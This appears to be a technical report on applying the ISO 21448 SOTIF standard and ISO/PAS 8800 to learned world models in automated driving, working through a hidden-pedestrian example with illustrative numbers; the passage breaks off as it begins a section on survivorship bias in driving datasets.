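# Applying the SOTIF standard to learned world models in automated driving

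## The SOTIF standard and learned world models

ISO 21448 is an international standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It covers harm that driver-assistance and automated driving systems cause while working exactly as built, because they are not good enough for the situation on the road. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in June 2022. Under the standard, developers look for traffic situations in which the system would behave dangerously, correct the problems they find, and then argue that the risk from situations nobody has found is acceptably small.

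A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how traffic will unfold after each action a car might take. Several recent driving systems use one to choose between possible trajectories, so a wrong prediction can put the car on the wrong path. No clause of the SOTIF standard deals specifically with world models, and little published work applies the standard to them clause by clause. Applying it therefore means starting largely from its general definitions.

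### Why a standard about faults was not enough

The older standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its users identify hazards at the vehicle level, set safety goals, and add measures against random hardware failures and systematic failures such as software bugs. The ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" (ISO, 2022), meaning that a vehicle that does what its specification demands is safe.

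The assumption that a system is safe unless something malfunctions is fair for an airbag controller. It fails for a car that has to build a picture of its surroundings from cameras, radar and laser scanners, because a detector with flawless hardware and bug-free code can still miss a pedestrian in dark clothes on a wet night. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how a perception module can be rated QM ("quality management") under ISO 26262, a rating that requires only ordinary quality control. The same module may misidentify objects under specific conditions and create a hazard without any hardware failure, which is the kind of hazard SOTIF covers.

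ISO 21448 covers emergency intervention systems and all levels of driving automation from 1 (driver assistance) to 5 (full automation), and it explicitly lists the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms among the causes it addresses. It excludes cyberattacks, direct harm from the technology itself (such as eye damage from a laser scanner), and older functions, such as airbags, that have well-trusted test methods. ISO/PAS 8800, a later specification on AI in road vehicles, supplements it. Compliance with an ISO standard is voluntary, while regulators set binding requirements. ISO is also revising the standard. The project record for the second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows a working draft, with study of that draft opening on 3 July 2026.

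### From a scenario to harm

The standard's central term is *functional insufficiency*, which has two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition activates it. ISO gives the example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification left it out. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability with the same effect, such as a sensor's short range or limited computing power. Developers may or may not know about an insufficiency, and much of the standard depends on whether they do.

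An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when a *triggering condition* is present. This is the specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to such behaviour. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events that connect them. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The performance insufficiency is the system's poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever features of the sign and road led to the error.

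The whole chain runs as follows:

triggering condition → functional insufficiency → output insufficiency → hazardous behaviour → hazardous event → harm

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) illustrates the SOTIF causal chain with an object detector. Bad weather or an unusual-looking obstacle activates a weakness in the detector, so it misses a stopped vehicle. The missed detection is the output insufficiency, and the car's resulting failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. This failure would hurt nobody on an empty road, but here it amounts to a hazardous event because the stopped vehicle blocks the lane. A collision follows unless somebody gains control of the situation, for instance because the driver in front pulls away.

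Misuse can enter the chain at two points. A driver who switches on a highway function in a city may supply the triggering condition, and ISO calls this direct misuse. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the system cannot correct a dangerous manoeuvre that the system makes.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima add two refinements that are important for prediction. First, the danger usually comes from a pattern of errors over time. If a detector misses an object once, the car may lose a moment of braking but can make up for it by braking harder afterwards. It cannot do so if the detector misses the object during the whole approach. Second, a prediction cannot be checked against ground truth when the car makes it, as a detection can. It should instead reflect the distribution of possible futures, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of a prediction that is wrong because it omits a turn another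 vehicle might plausibly make. By that criterion, a prediction can be faulty even if it matches what then happens.

The German paper *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), on finding triggering conditions, points out that ISO 21448 uses the term "hazardous behaviour" throughout but never defines it. Developers have to decide for themselves what counts as hazardous, for example by setting a deceleration limit above which unwanted braking qualifies.

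### Four areas of scenarios

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know of them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Area 3, which engineers often call "unknown unsafe", is the one that worries people. Engineers talk of shrinking it when a test drive, simulation or analysis reveals a scenario that makes the system misbehave, which moves that scenario from area 3 to area 2. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) gives a small example from robotics. Generated test layouts with dense clusters of obstacles near a simulated robot's starting point caused collisions, long detours and timeouts, which exposed a gap in the robot's navigation policy and made those scenarios known. Discovering a scenario does not make the system safer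 by itself. Developers still have to change the system, or restrict where it may operate, until the scenario no longer leads to hazardous behaviour and belongs in area 1.

The size of an area in the picture represents the number of scenarios in it and does not directly measure risk. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that, under the standard, the argument for release also needs the severity of the harm and the probability of meeting each scenario. As a hypothetical example, suppose area 3 holds 1,000 rare scenarios, each of which a car meets once in a billion hours, and one more common scenario that it meets once in 100,000 hours, all equally severe. Finding the 1,000 rare scenarios would nearly empty the area and remove one dangerous encounter per million hours. Finding the more common scenario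 would barely change the area's size but would remove ten dangerous encounters per million hours.

No one has a way to measure area 3 either. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a systematic review, found that the standard provides no method or metric for determining the size of the hazardous set and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. Developers can evaluate the risk of known scenarios one by one, but they depend on statistical testing for unknown ones.

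### The activities in order

Clauses 1 to 4 of the standard are introductory. The work itself is in clauses 5 to 13, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise in a form close to this one:

| Clause | Subject | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specification and design | Specify the function, its operating conditions and the system design |
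| 6 | Hazards | Identify hazardous behaviours, evaluate them, set acceptance criteria |
| 7 | Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Search for both and judge the system's response |
| 8 | Functional modifications | Improve or restrict the function, then return to clause 5 |
| 9 | Verification and validation strategy | Choose test methods and set validation targets |
| 10 | Known scenarios | Test sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system |
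| 11 | Unknown scenarios | Show that the residual risk meets the acceptance criteria |
| 12 | Achievement of SOTIF | Review the evidence and recommend for or against release |
| 13 | Operation phase | Monitor the system in the field and resolve new issues |

The "operating conditions" of clause 5 form the *operational design domain* (ODD), which consists of the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developers designed the system. Clause 6 removes a behaviour from the process if every hazard it could cause is either controllable in general or harmless. For the remaining behaviours, an *acceptance criterion* sets how much risk is tolerable, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres. Clause 9 turns this criterion into a testable *validation target*, such as a set number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour.

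The process is a loop, though the table makes it look like a sequence. Whenever the risk fails the acceptance criteria, the developers go to clause 8, modify the system and start again from the specification. Under clause 13, this process continues after the cars are on sale.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen question whether developers can write complete enough specifications before deployment. They grant that the standard expects an iterative, experimental search for hazards, but argue that it also presumes such specifications are achievable. It is possible to see what "complete enough" might mean for a hand-written braking rule, but a network that has learned its behaviour from driving data has no comparable list of rules to complete.

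### What a world model computes

A car never has direct access to the state of the street. It has a history $h_t$, made up of everything its sensors have observed up to time $t$ and the actions it has taken so far. In the formulation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a world model first compresses this history into an internal state,

$$z_t = e(h_t),$$

where $e$ is a learned encoder. It then predicts what comes next, given an action $a_t$:

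$$p(z_{t+1}, o_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, and $p$ is a probability distribution over next states and observations. The model may also predict rewards, safety costs or the end of an episode. It may output one future instead of a distribution, and it may leave out observations. The action is essential because it lets the model predict different outcomes for braking and for continuing to drive.

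The internal state $z_t$ is a learned summary, and later steps cannot recover what the encoder discards. Wang and colleagues note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For example, a person may have walked behind a van two seconds ago in one history but not in the other. If the encoder maps both histories to nearly the same $z_t$, the prediction step cannot distinguish them, however accurate it is.

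A *rollout* is a chain of such predictions. The model predicts the state one step ahead, uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats until it has covered the next few seconds. The *planner*, the component that compares candidate trajectories and picks one to drive, can run a rollout for each candidate to predict its outcome.

WoTE, a system that Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model*, built and tested, shows the mechanism concretely. An encoder fuses camera images and laser scans into a coarse grid of features seen from above (BEV stands for "bird's-eye view"), as small as 8 by 8 cells. A second network proposes candidate trajectories by adjusting a stock of typical ones, which the developers obtained by clustering recorded expert driving. For candidate $i$ the world model then computes

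$$(B^i_{t+K}, a^i_{t+K}) = \text{WorldModel}(B^i_{t+K-1}, a^i_{t+K-1}),$$

where $B$ is the bird's-eye-view state and $a$ an encoding of the trajectory. A reward model reads the current and predicted states and scores the candidate on its likeness to expert driving, on collisions, on staying within the drivable area, on time to collision, comfort and progress. The car drives the candidate with the highest score.

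Driving logs do not contain all the data needed to train such a model. A log records only the future that followed from the driver's actions, but the model has to predict a future for every candidate trajectory. Li and colleagues use a traffic simulator to generate the missing futures and the target scores. For trajectories nobody drove, WoTE therefore learns how the simulated road users respond, and any weakness in that simulation can become a performance insufficiency of the car.

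Rollouts also require more computation as the number of candidates and the length of the prediction grow, and errors can accumulate as each step builds on the last. Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) therefore avoid rollouts in *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. Their system, RFWorld, computes one shared memory of the scene, shaped by training on future scenes, and retrieves the parts relevant to each of 1,024 candidate trajectories. It scored 90.5 on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark built from real sensor data, the highest score among the learned methods in their comparison. But the shared memory does not depend on the candidate action, so RFWorld fits the definition above only loosely. It also does not predict a future for each candidate, so a safety engineer cannot inspect a predicted scene to understand why it selected one trajectory over the others.

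### Families of world models

Surveys classify learned world models in different ways, and many systems fit more than one category. For a safety analysis, it is most useful to classify them by the form of their predictions, because that determines what an engineer can check.

*Latent* models predict only a compact internal state. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes one example, Think2Drive, which learns how traffic evolves in a low-dimensional space and trains a driving policy there on large numbers of imagined drives. These models are fast, but the state is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning, so if the model omits a pedestrian, the error may not be visible in the state.

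*Video-generating* models predict future camera images. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) lists Vista and GAIA-2 among them, both of which take actions as input. Anyone can watch the output, but a convincing video may still show physically impossible events. Zeng and Dong warn that better visual fidelity does not necessarily make driving safer once the car acts on the predictions.

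*Occupancy-based* models predict which parts of the space around the car will be filled. OccWorld forecasts the car's motion and the three-dimensional occupancy of the scene together. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), this preserves geometric structure over the prediction and makes long-range planning more accurate than it is with camera-only models. An engineer can test directly for an occupied cell in the car's path. These models are weak on rare objects and on whatever the sensors cannot see. Bird's-eye-view models such as WoTE are similar but use a flat map instead of a volume.

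The same model can also be used in different ways. A planner may use its predictions while the car is driving, a driving policy may be trained on its rollouts beforehand and not use the model afterwards, or engineers may use it as a simulator to test another system. When a planner uses the model during driving, a misprediction can lead directly to a manoeuvre.

### A parked van

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, analyse a car that approaches a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step into the road. In their reading, the hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to brake in time. The functional insufficiency is the car's inability to predict the behaviour of hidden pedestrians, which results from a specification that did not state that hidden areas can contain people. The triggering condition is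 the presence of a pedestrian in such an area. Their analysis applies to any implementation, learned or hand-written.

This report extends the example by adding a world model, and all the numbers in this version are invented for illustration. A car drives at 40 km/h along a city street towards a parked van. Its planner considers three trajectories, and the world model rolls each one out over the next few seconds. A pedestrian is hidden behind the van, but every rollout shows the space behind it as empty.

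| Candidate | Speed past the van | Score | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 40 km/h | 0.91 | 14.4 m |
| Move over by one metre | 40 km/h | 0.84 | 14.4 m |
| Slow down | 20 km/h | 0.78 | 5.0 m |

The predicted future contains no people, so slowing down would only delay the car, and the planner keeps its speed. The pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, and the car hits them at about 28 km/h. If the car had been travelling at 20 km/h, it would have stopped with five metres to spare. These figures assume half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s².

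No component malfunctioned. If no requirement covered people in hidden areas, this is an insufficiency of specification. If a requirement did cover them but the model still gave a pedestrian far too little probability, perhaps because its training data contained few such cases, it is an insufficiency of performance. In both cases, the output insufficiency is the same empty space in the rollout.

Accuracy figures would hardly reveal the problem. If someone steps out on one pass in 10,000, a model that always predicts an empty street is right on the other 9,999. Its fault is leaving out a plausible future, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe. But the same misprediction would have harmed nobody if the planner had ranked "slow down" first for another reason, such as a curve ahead. An error becomes hazardous through the choice it leads to, so the analysis has to follow the prediction through to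 the ranking of the candidates.

The hidden-pedestrian scenario is in area 3 until somebody thinks of it. Listing "pedestrian behind parked vehicle" moves it to area 2, at least on paper. But a learned model may cope with an adult behind a white van at noon and fail with a child behind a dark one at dusk, and developers can't determine from its design documents where the boundary between success and failure lies.

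## Setting the world model's role and its safety requirements

Developers can only look for the boundary between success and failure once they have decided what the world model is for. The same misprediction can cause a car to hit a pedestrian if the model is used for driving, cause another network to learn the wrong behavior if it is used for training, or let a faulty driving system pass if it is used for testing. Each of these problems requires different evidence.

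### What the model is for

A world model can be used to choose actions in the car (*planning with a model*), train a driving policy (*learning from imagination*) or test another system (*model-mediated evaluation*). These terms come from Wang and colleagues, and the table is this report's own application of them to SOTIF.

| Role | How an error reaches the road | Evidence the developers need |
|---|---|---|
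| Choosing actions in the car | The planner picks a dangerous trajectory | Error rates on the trajectories the planner compares, and on the resulting rankings |
| Generating training experience | The trained policy keeps the model's bias | Tests of the finished policy on data the model did not produce |
| Testing another system | A fault in that system goes unnoticed | A match between simulation and reality across the ODD, and independence from the tested system |

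When a world model is used to choose actions, the planner's search determines which predictions matter. A poor forecast is harmless if the planner never proposes that trajectory, but a small error may matter if it changes which of two closely scored candidates the planner picks. Testing therefore needs more than recorded human driving, which may not include the trajectories the planner compares.

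A world model that generates training experience is in effect part of the dataset, and the safety requirements apply to the policy. If pedestrians rarely stepped out from behind vans in the rollouts, the policy had little training signal for slowing down near vans, and testing it in the same world model would not reveal the gap.

A world model that tests a driving system has to be independent of it. Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data can create common-mode failure, in which one flaw affects both. If the world model and the driving system share an encoder that loses track of people who walk behind vans, those people disappear from the simulation, the system drives through at full speed, and the test records a pass. Even an independent world model needs separate evidence that it is a credible simulator.

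If the model chooses actions, the developers also have to decide whether anything can overrule it. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that world-model outputs should inform safety mechanisms in the running system but stay separate from the enforcement of constraints. A separate safety filter receives the model's forecasts and their uncertainty, then uses its own criteria to allow, change or block the planned action. A good filter allows the world model a higher error rate. But *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) cautions that such checks give only local protection, and a filter that blocks collisions with detected objects would not protect a pedestrian the system hasn't detected. The car in the parked-van example has no filter, so its planner and world model must together meet the whole requirement.

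### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 requires developers to look for functional insufficiencies, but a component that learns its behaviour from data also needs requirements on that data. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a publicly available specification (PAS), supplies them. It defines an AI model as something that generates predictions or inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte and colleagues note that this covers all machine learning and some older expert systems, but not systems that only follow predefined rules. A learned world model clearly fits this definition. If it kept learning in the car, further requirements could apply.

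The specification's AI safety lifecycle begins once vehicle-level analysis under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 has produced safety requirements for the AI system. According to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), the developers then define the input space, meaning both the road conditions and the format of the sensor data, and refine the safety requirements until a learned component can meet them. Each refined requirement must trace back to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. The developers must also report every part of the input space in which the component falls short. The vehicle team may have to restrict the function in those conditions, which links the specification back to clause 8 of the SOTIF standard.

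Datasets have their own lifecycle, from collection to maintenance. Developers must analyse how gaps in the data could violate a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and trace each dataset requirement to the AI safety requirement it serves. They then test the AI components, the integrated AI system and finally the AI system inside the vehicle. Every phase contributes part of an *assurance argument*, a structure of claims and evidence that the AI system is safe enough. After release, developers monitor the system and need new approval for any modified version.

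### The stop-sign use case

Hawkins, who works on safety cases at the University of York, applied part of this lifecycle to a camera-based stop-sign detector. BSI, the British standards body, published the use case in January 2025. Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and divides it by the number of signs a car is likely to meet over that distance, which gives a tolerable chance of missing any one of them. He then uses the frame rate, the car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking to derive the requirement that the detector correctly detect and locate a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Another requirement limits false detections, because needless braking can cause rear-end collisions, and a third allows a position error of at most 1.2 metres.

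Training requires a number to optimise, so Hawkins expresses these requirements as a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The detector must reach this threshold across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

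One difficulty was the composite score, which measures the overlap between boxes in an image. The safety requirement is in metres on the road, so developers have to justify that a score of 0.90 satisfies all the original requirements. The 95% figure has a similar problem, which the use case does not resolve. A detector could score 95% by missing one frame in 20 of every sign, which is probably safe because the car gets many chances to see each sign. It could also score 95% by missing every frame of one sign in 20, for instance because those signs stand in fog, and the car would then run many stop signs.

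The dataset caused more problems. Its roughly 52,000 images came from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that do not apply on UK roads. Signs warning of particular wildlife were so rare that the team merged them into one class. The team also added synthetic images of heavy rain because there were too few real ones. The dataset was supposed to represent each viable combination of conditions. The levels listed in the use case give 1,728 combinations, some of them impossible. Showing each of the 43 classes of sign once in every combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset.

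In the final tests, the chosen detector kept its mAP of 0.90 only up to a certain level of artificial haze. Hawkins states that the detector should be no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but the reported result is only a comparison with the mAP threshold and includes no human drivers. The use case covers one pass through the lifecycle, and Hawkins expects a real project to repeat it, perhaps renegotiating how much fog the vehicle has to handle. Someone can compare a detector's output with a labelled image, but a world model also has to be checked on futures that did not happen, for which there are no such labels.

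### From a collision back to a prediction

MoSAFE, the analysis method that accompanies the error model described earlier, derives component requirements from hazardous vehicle behaviour, such as an interruption in braking. It works out which sequences of errors in each component could cause that behaviour. In the test case, a real automated-driving software stack brakes for a stationary vehicle in a detailed simulator. When the detector missed the vehicle in 23 consecutive frames at the worst moment, the car avoided a collision in all 100 runs. At 24 frames it crashed in 17% of runs, and at 27 it crashed in all of them. An earlier calculation had put the safe limit at a more cautious 16 frames. The resulting requirement limits the probability of 24 or more misses within the 56 frames of the approach.

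The same reasoning works for the parked van, though what follows is an original application with invented numbers. Nolte and colleagues set the safety goal for this scene as preventing collisions with vulnerable road users. To make that measurable, suppose the vehicle may cause at most one undesired event per million kilometres, the figure that *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* gives as an example of a SOTIF target. Suppose further that the developers allot a tenth of it to people stepping out of hidden areas. The collision rate must then satisfy

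$$n \cdot q \cdot m \cdot c \le 10^{-7} \text{ per km}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of parked vehicles with a hidden area behind them that the car passes per kilometre, say 2, and $q$ is the chance that somebody steps out on a given pass, 1 in 10,000 as before. The factor $m$ is the probability that the planner still ranks a dangerously fast trajectory first at the last moment when slowing down would help, given that somebody is about to step out. The factor $c$ is the chance that this ends in a collision, and setting it to 1 is the cautious choice. Solving for $m$ gives

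$$m \le \frac{10^{-7}}{2 \times 10^{-4}} = 5 \times 10^{-4},$$

or one wrong ranking in 2,000 such encounters. A real target for hitting pedestrians might well be stricter, and would tighten the bound in proportion.

The next step is to find out which predictions produce a wrong ranking. With an empty street in every rollout, "keep speed" scored 0.91 and "slow down" 0.78. Suppose the planner also subtracts a collision penalty $C$, multiplied by the predicted probability $p$ that somebody steps out. Slowing down avoids the collision, so it wins when

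$$0.91 - pC < 0.78, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{0.13}{C}.$$

For a penalty of 10,000, the threshold is 1.3 in 100,000, so the model can underestimate the true chance of 1 in 10,000 by a factor of more than seven before the ranking becomes wrong. For a penalty of 1,000, the threshold rises to 1.3 in 10,000, and the planner would keep its speed even if the model predicted the true chance exactly. Improving the world model could not correct this, because the insufficiency is in the planner's specification.

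Timing matters as well. To be down to 20 km/h when the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, a car that brakes gently at 2 m/s² after half a second of delay has to start about 39 metres before the crossing point. It reaches that point some five seconds later, so the rollout must extend at least that far. Put together, the requirements look like this:

| Level | Illustrative requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
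| Vehicle | At most one collision per 10 million km with people stepping out of hidden areas | Safety goal |
| Planner | Prefer a trajectory that allows the car to stop whenever $p$ exceeds 1.3 in 100,000 | Score gap and collision penalty |
| World model, output | State $p$ for each hidden area at least 39 m and 5 s ahead | Braking distance |
| World model, performance | Exceed the threshold on 99.95% of passes on which somebody does step out | Bound on $m$ |
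| Dataset | Contain labelled hidden areas, with and without people emerging | World-model performance |

The dataset requirement builds on Nolte and colleagues' requirement that occluded areas be labelled in the training data. The performance requirement should hold separately for children, dusk, rain and so on, so that good results with adults at noon cannot make up for bad ones elsewhere. The developers also need to limit unnecessary slowing, because a model that gave every van a probability of 1 in 10,000 would meet the performance requirement but make the car crawl past every parked van.

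Some designs could not meet the output requirement. A model that predicts one future will nearly always predict an empty street. If a model sampled 100 futures per decision at the true rate, somebody would step out in at least one of them in only about one decision in a hundred. For events this rare, the model has to output the probability directly.

Developers need about 6,000 independent encounters without a wrong ranking to show with 95% confidence that $m$ is below 1 in 2,000. On the road, at one encounter every 5,000 kilometres, this would take 30 million kilometres of driving. The 1 in 2,000 limit depends on the estimates of $n$ and $q$. If people step out ten times as often as assumed, the tolerable error rate is ten times lower. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* makes the general point that safety conclusions hold only under their assumptions about dynamics,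 uncertainty and operating conditions.

The derivation requires a planner with explicit scores. MoSAFE works backwards through conventional software and stops at the learned components, which are tested instead. It does not work for systems that consist mainly of neural networks, because engineers cannot interpret the signals between their parts. In WoTE, for example, a learned reward model takes the predicted state directly as input, so there may be no number $p$ for an engineer to check. The developers could still measure $m$ by counting wrong rankings, but they would not know how much of it the world model caused.

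### Why average accuracy is the wrong target

Average error, the usual measure for a predictor, masks failures to predict the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van, just as the share of correct predictions does. If a model misplaces the emerging pedestrian by five metres on one pass in 10,000, its mean position error rises by only half a millimetre. A competing model that never predicts anyone stepping out, but predicts every other road user's position a centimetre more accurately, would have a lower mean error.

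The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces this problem to training. Learning algorithms minimise the average loss over a dataset, so they tend to sacrifice performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. The report recommends dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting a separate error rate for each, with lower rates where the harm would be more severe. It also recommends calibrated uncertainty. For example, if a component predicts a set of places a pedestrian may go next and assigns a probability of 0.99 that the set includes the true destination, the set should include it 99% of the time in that scenario. This is a much better kind of requirement, although 0.99 would be too weak here. If each miss leads to a wrong ranking, missing the true destination in 1% of encounters gives an error rate 20 times the 0.05% bound.

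Selection by the planner makes averages even less informative. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 1,024 candidates, as RFWorld does, and the forecast for each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous trajectory look excellent. If these errors were independent, about 64% of decisions would include at least one such trajectory, and the planner would tend to choose it. Errors on similar trajectories are likely to be correlated, so the real figure would be lower. But the error rate on the chosen trajectory, the only one the vehicle follows, can still be far higher than the average over all candidates.

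Video quality is an even worse target. The most realistic video of a street with a parked van usually shows nothing happening, so a realism score would favor it. A blurry prediction with a faint figure beside the van would be more useful to the planner than a sharp one without the figure.

### Does AI need its own safety analysis?

Nolte and colleagues think that research and standards separate "AI" from "non-AI" safety problems too strictly. Much of the difficulty comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation, whether the system is learned or hand-written. They therefore recommend analysing hazards at the level of behaviour first. For example, following a lane too fast past a hidden area is hazardous whether the cause is a broken sensor, a missing specification or a badly trained network. Analyses specific to each cause can follow. They accept that some problems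 are specific to AI, such as unrepresentative datasets and networks whose output changes sharply after a slight change in input.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by a team at Qualcomm, focuses on the AI component. Its example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception system misidentifies a similar nearby road as the motorway and offers the function to the driver, who accepts. The functional-safety analysis rates this as only QM. The SOTIF analysis gives the same severity and controllability ratings but, because both are above zero, requires an assessment of the residual risk. The Qualcomm team concludes that AI perception components need a full SOTIF assessment whatever their functional-safety rating, followed by ISO/PAS 8800 if that assessment finds a hazard.

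This example supports Nolte and colleagues more than its conclusion suggests. The team found the hazard by analysing vehicle behaviour, and would have found the same one if the perception system had consisted of hand-written rules. The AI-specific work contributes in the next step, when the team derives requirements for robustness, sensor drift and consistent performance in urban and rural areas. A behaviour-level analysis would probably not have produced those requirements.

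But the derived numbers have no clear connection to the risk target. The module must classify its surroundings correctly at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second. At that rate it produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours, and the 99% requirement would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. The two limits are consistent only if they count different things, such as single outputs and lasting errors, and the paper does not explain what each one counts. It proposes measuring the risk and tightening thresholds, for instance from 0.80 to 0.85 confidence, until the system meets the target. This is sensible, but it relies on tests that can measure the risk.

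Nolte and colleagues identify the same gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which presupposes system-level requirements and offers no specific method for turning them into metrics for an AI component. They propose using a *behavioural competency*, a required ability with a stated performance, such as "responding to occluded vulnerable road users". They call it a starting point and have tried it only on a hypothetical case. For the parked van, the behaviour-level analysis is enough to set the bound on $m$, but the developers need an analysis of the model and its data to find out that the model fails with children at dusk.

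### Correlations and interventions

Another objection is that prediction and assurance involve different questions. Zou (2026) makes this argument in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a post from the University of York. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but assurance often requires knowing the causal effect of worse visibility on safety. Zou draws on Judea Pearl's distinction between predicting what is likely to happen and working out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions.

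The parked van shows why this matters for planning, again with invented numbers. Suppose half of all passes take place where local drivers know that children play. Somebody steps out on 199 in a million of these passes, and on 1 in a million elsewhere, which averages out at 1 in 10,000. Drivers keep their speed on 5% of the risky passes and 95% of the others. The model cannot see what the drivers know. In its training data, somebody steps out on only about 11 in a million fast passes, because careful drivers had already slowed down at the dangerous ones. In Pearl's notation,

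$$P(\text{steps out} \mid \text{fast}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}, \qquad P(\text{steps out} \mid do(\text{fast})) = 10^{-4}.$$

The $do$ means that the speed is set from outside, regardless of what the driver knew, as it is when the planner considers keeping the car's current speed. If a model has learned the left-hand figure perfectly, its estimate is below the threshold of 1.3 in 100,000, so the car does not slow down. The model's predictions would still pass any test on recorded human driving, including a test of calibration.

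A world model that takes the car's action as an input can still mispredict the effects of interventions if the actions in its training data depended on something the model cannot observe. Simulated futures like those used to train WoTE can remove this dependence, provided that simulated pedestrians appear independently of the speed chosen for the car. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, which covers theoretical work on agents, describes the intuition that an agent which keeps achieving its goal under many disturbances must have learned how the world works causally. Even if this is right, a safety engineer cannot start from it, because it assumes robustness under disturbances, which the safety case has to establish.

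York's alternative, proposed by Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, is a model that explicitly represents, in machine-verifiable form, the conditions under which a system can operate safely. It combines symbolic constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies, and the paper illustrates how to use it to analyse hazards and derive requirements for driving. For the van, such a model might link the size of the hidden area, the presence of children and the car's speed to collision risk, so that an engineer could change one factor and trace the effects. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly proposes that AI models extract a symbolic world model from sensor data and that engineers share it across testing, verification and operation. It warns against treating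 that symbolic model as unquestionable ground truth.

Neither proposal replaces the network the car uses to predict traffic. Both give engineers a useful place to write down their causal assumptions, but somebody still has to think of the hidden pedestrian before it can appear in the diagram. The driving examples show only that the York method is usable. Showing that it finds more hazards than ordinary hazard analysis would require a comparison of the two. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* supports the underlying worry, judging it unlikely that image analysis alone can yield reliable models of how objects interact. Yet a learned model can support a claim about an intervention if the developers test that intervention directly. For the parked van, they could run tests with dummies on a closed track and choose the car's speed at random, so that speed is unrelated to whether a dummy is behind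 the van.

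## How learned world models mispredict

A track test shows whether a model predicts an intervention correctly in the situations that testers stage. Developers need to know how world models tend to go wrong to choose those situations well and to compile the list of functional insufficiencies that clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires. Most measurements come from models that generate video, whose mistakes people can see. It is less certain how far the results apply to models that predict compact states or bird's-eye-view maps.

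### Data in which almost everyone survives

Driving datasets contain hardly any crashes, because collisions are rare and the drivers who record the data usually brake or swerve in time. A model trained on such data has examples of dangerous situations, such as vans cutting in and pedestrians crossing, but nearly all of them end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls this *survivorship bias*.

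The Wisconsin team tested the effect on 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents involving the car that carried the camera. They gave two open driving models, Vista (2024) and GEM (2025), a single camera frame and the path the car actually drove, and had each generate the next 25 frames. The predictions started about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Neither model received information about how the other road users would move. Assessors who could not see the models' names then judged whether each video showed a collision.

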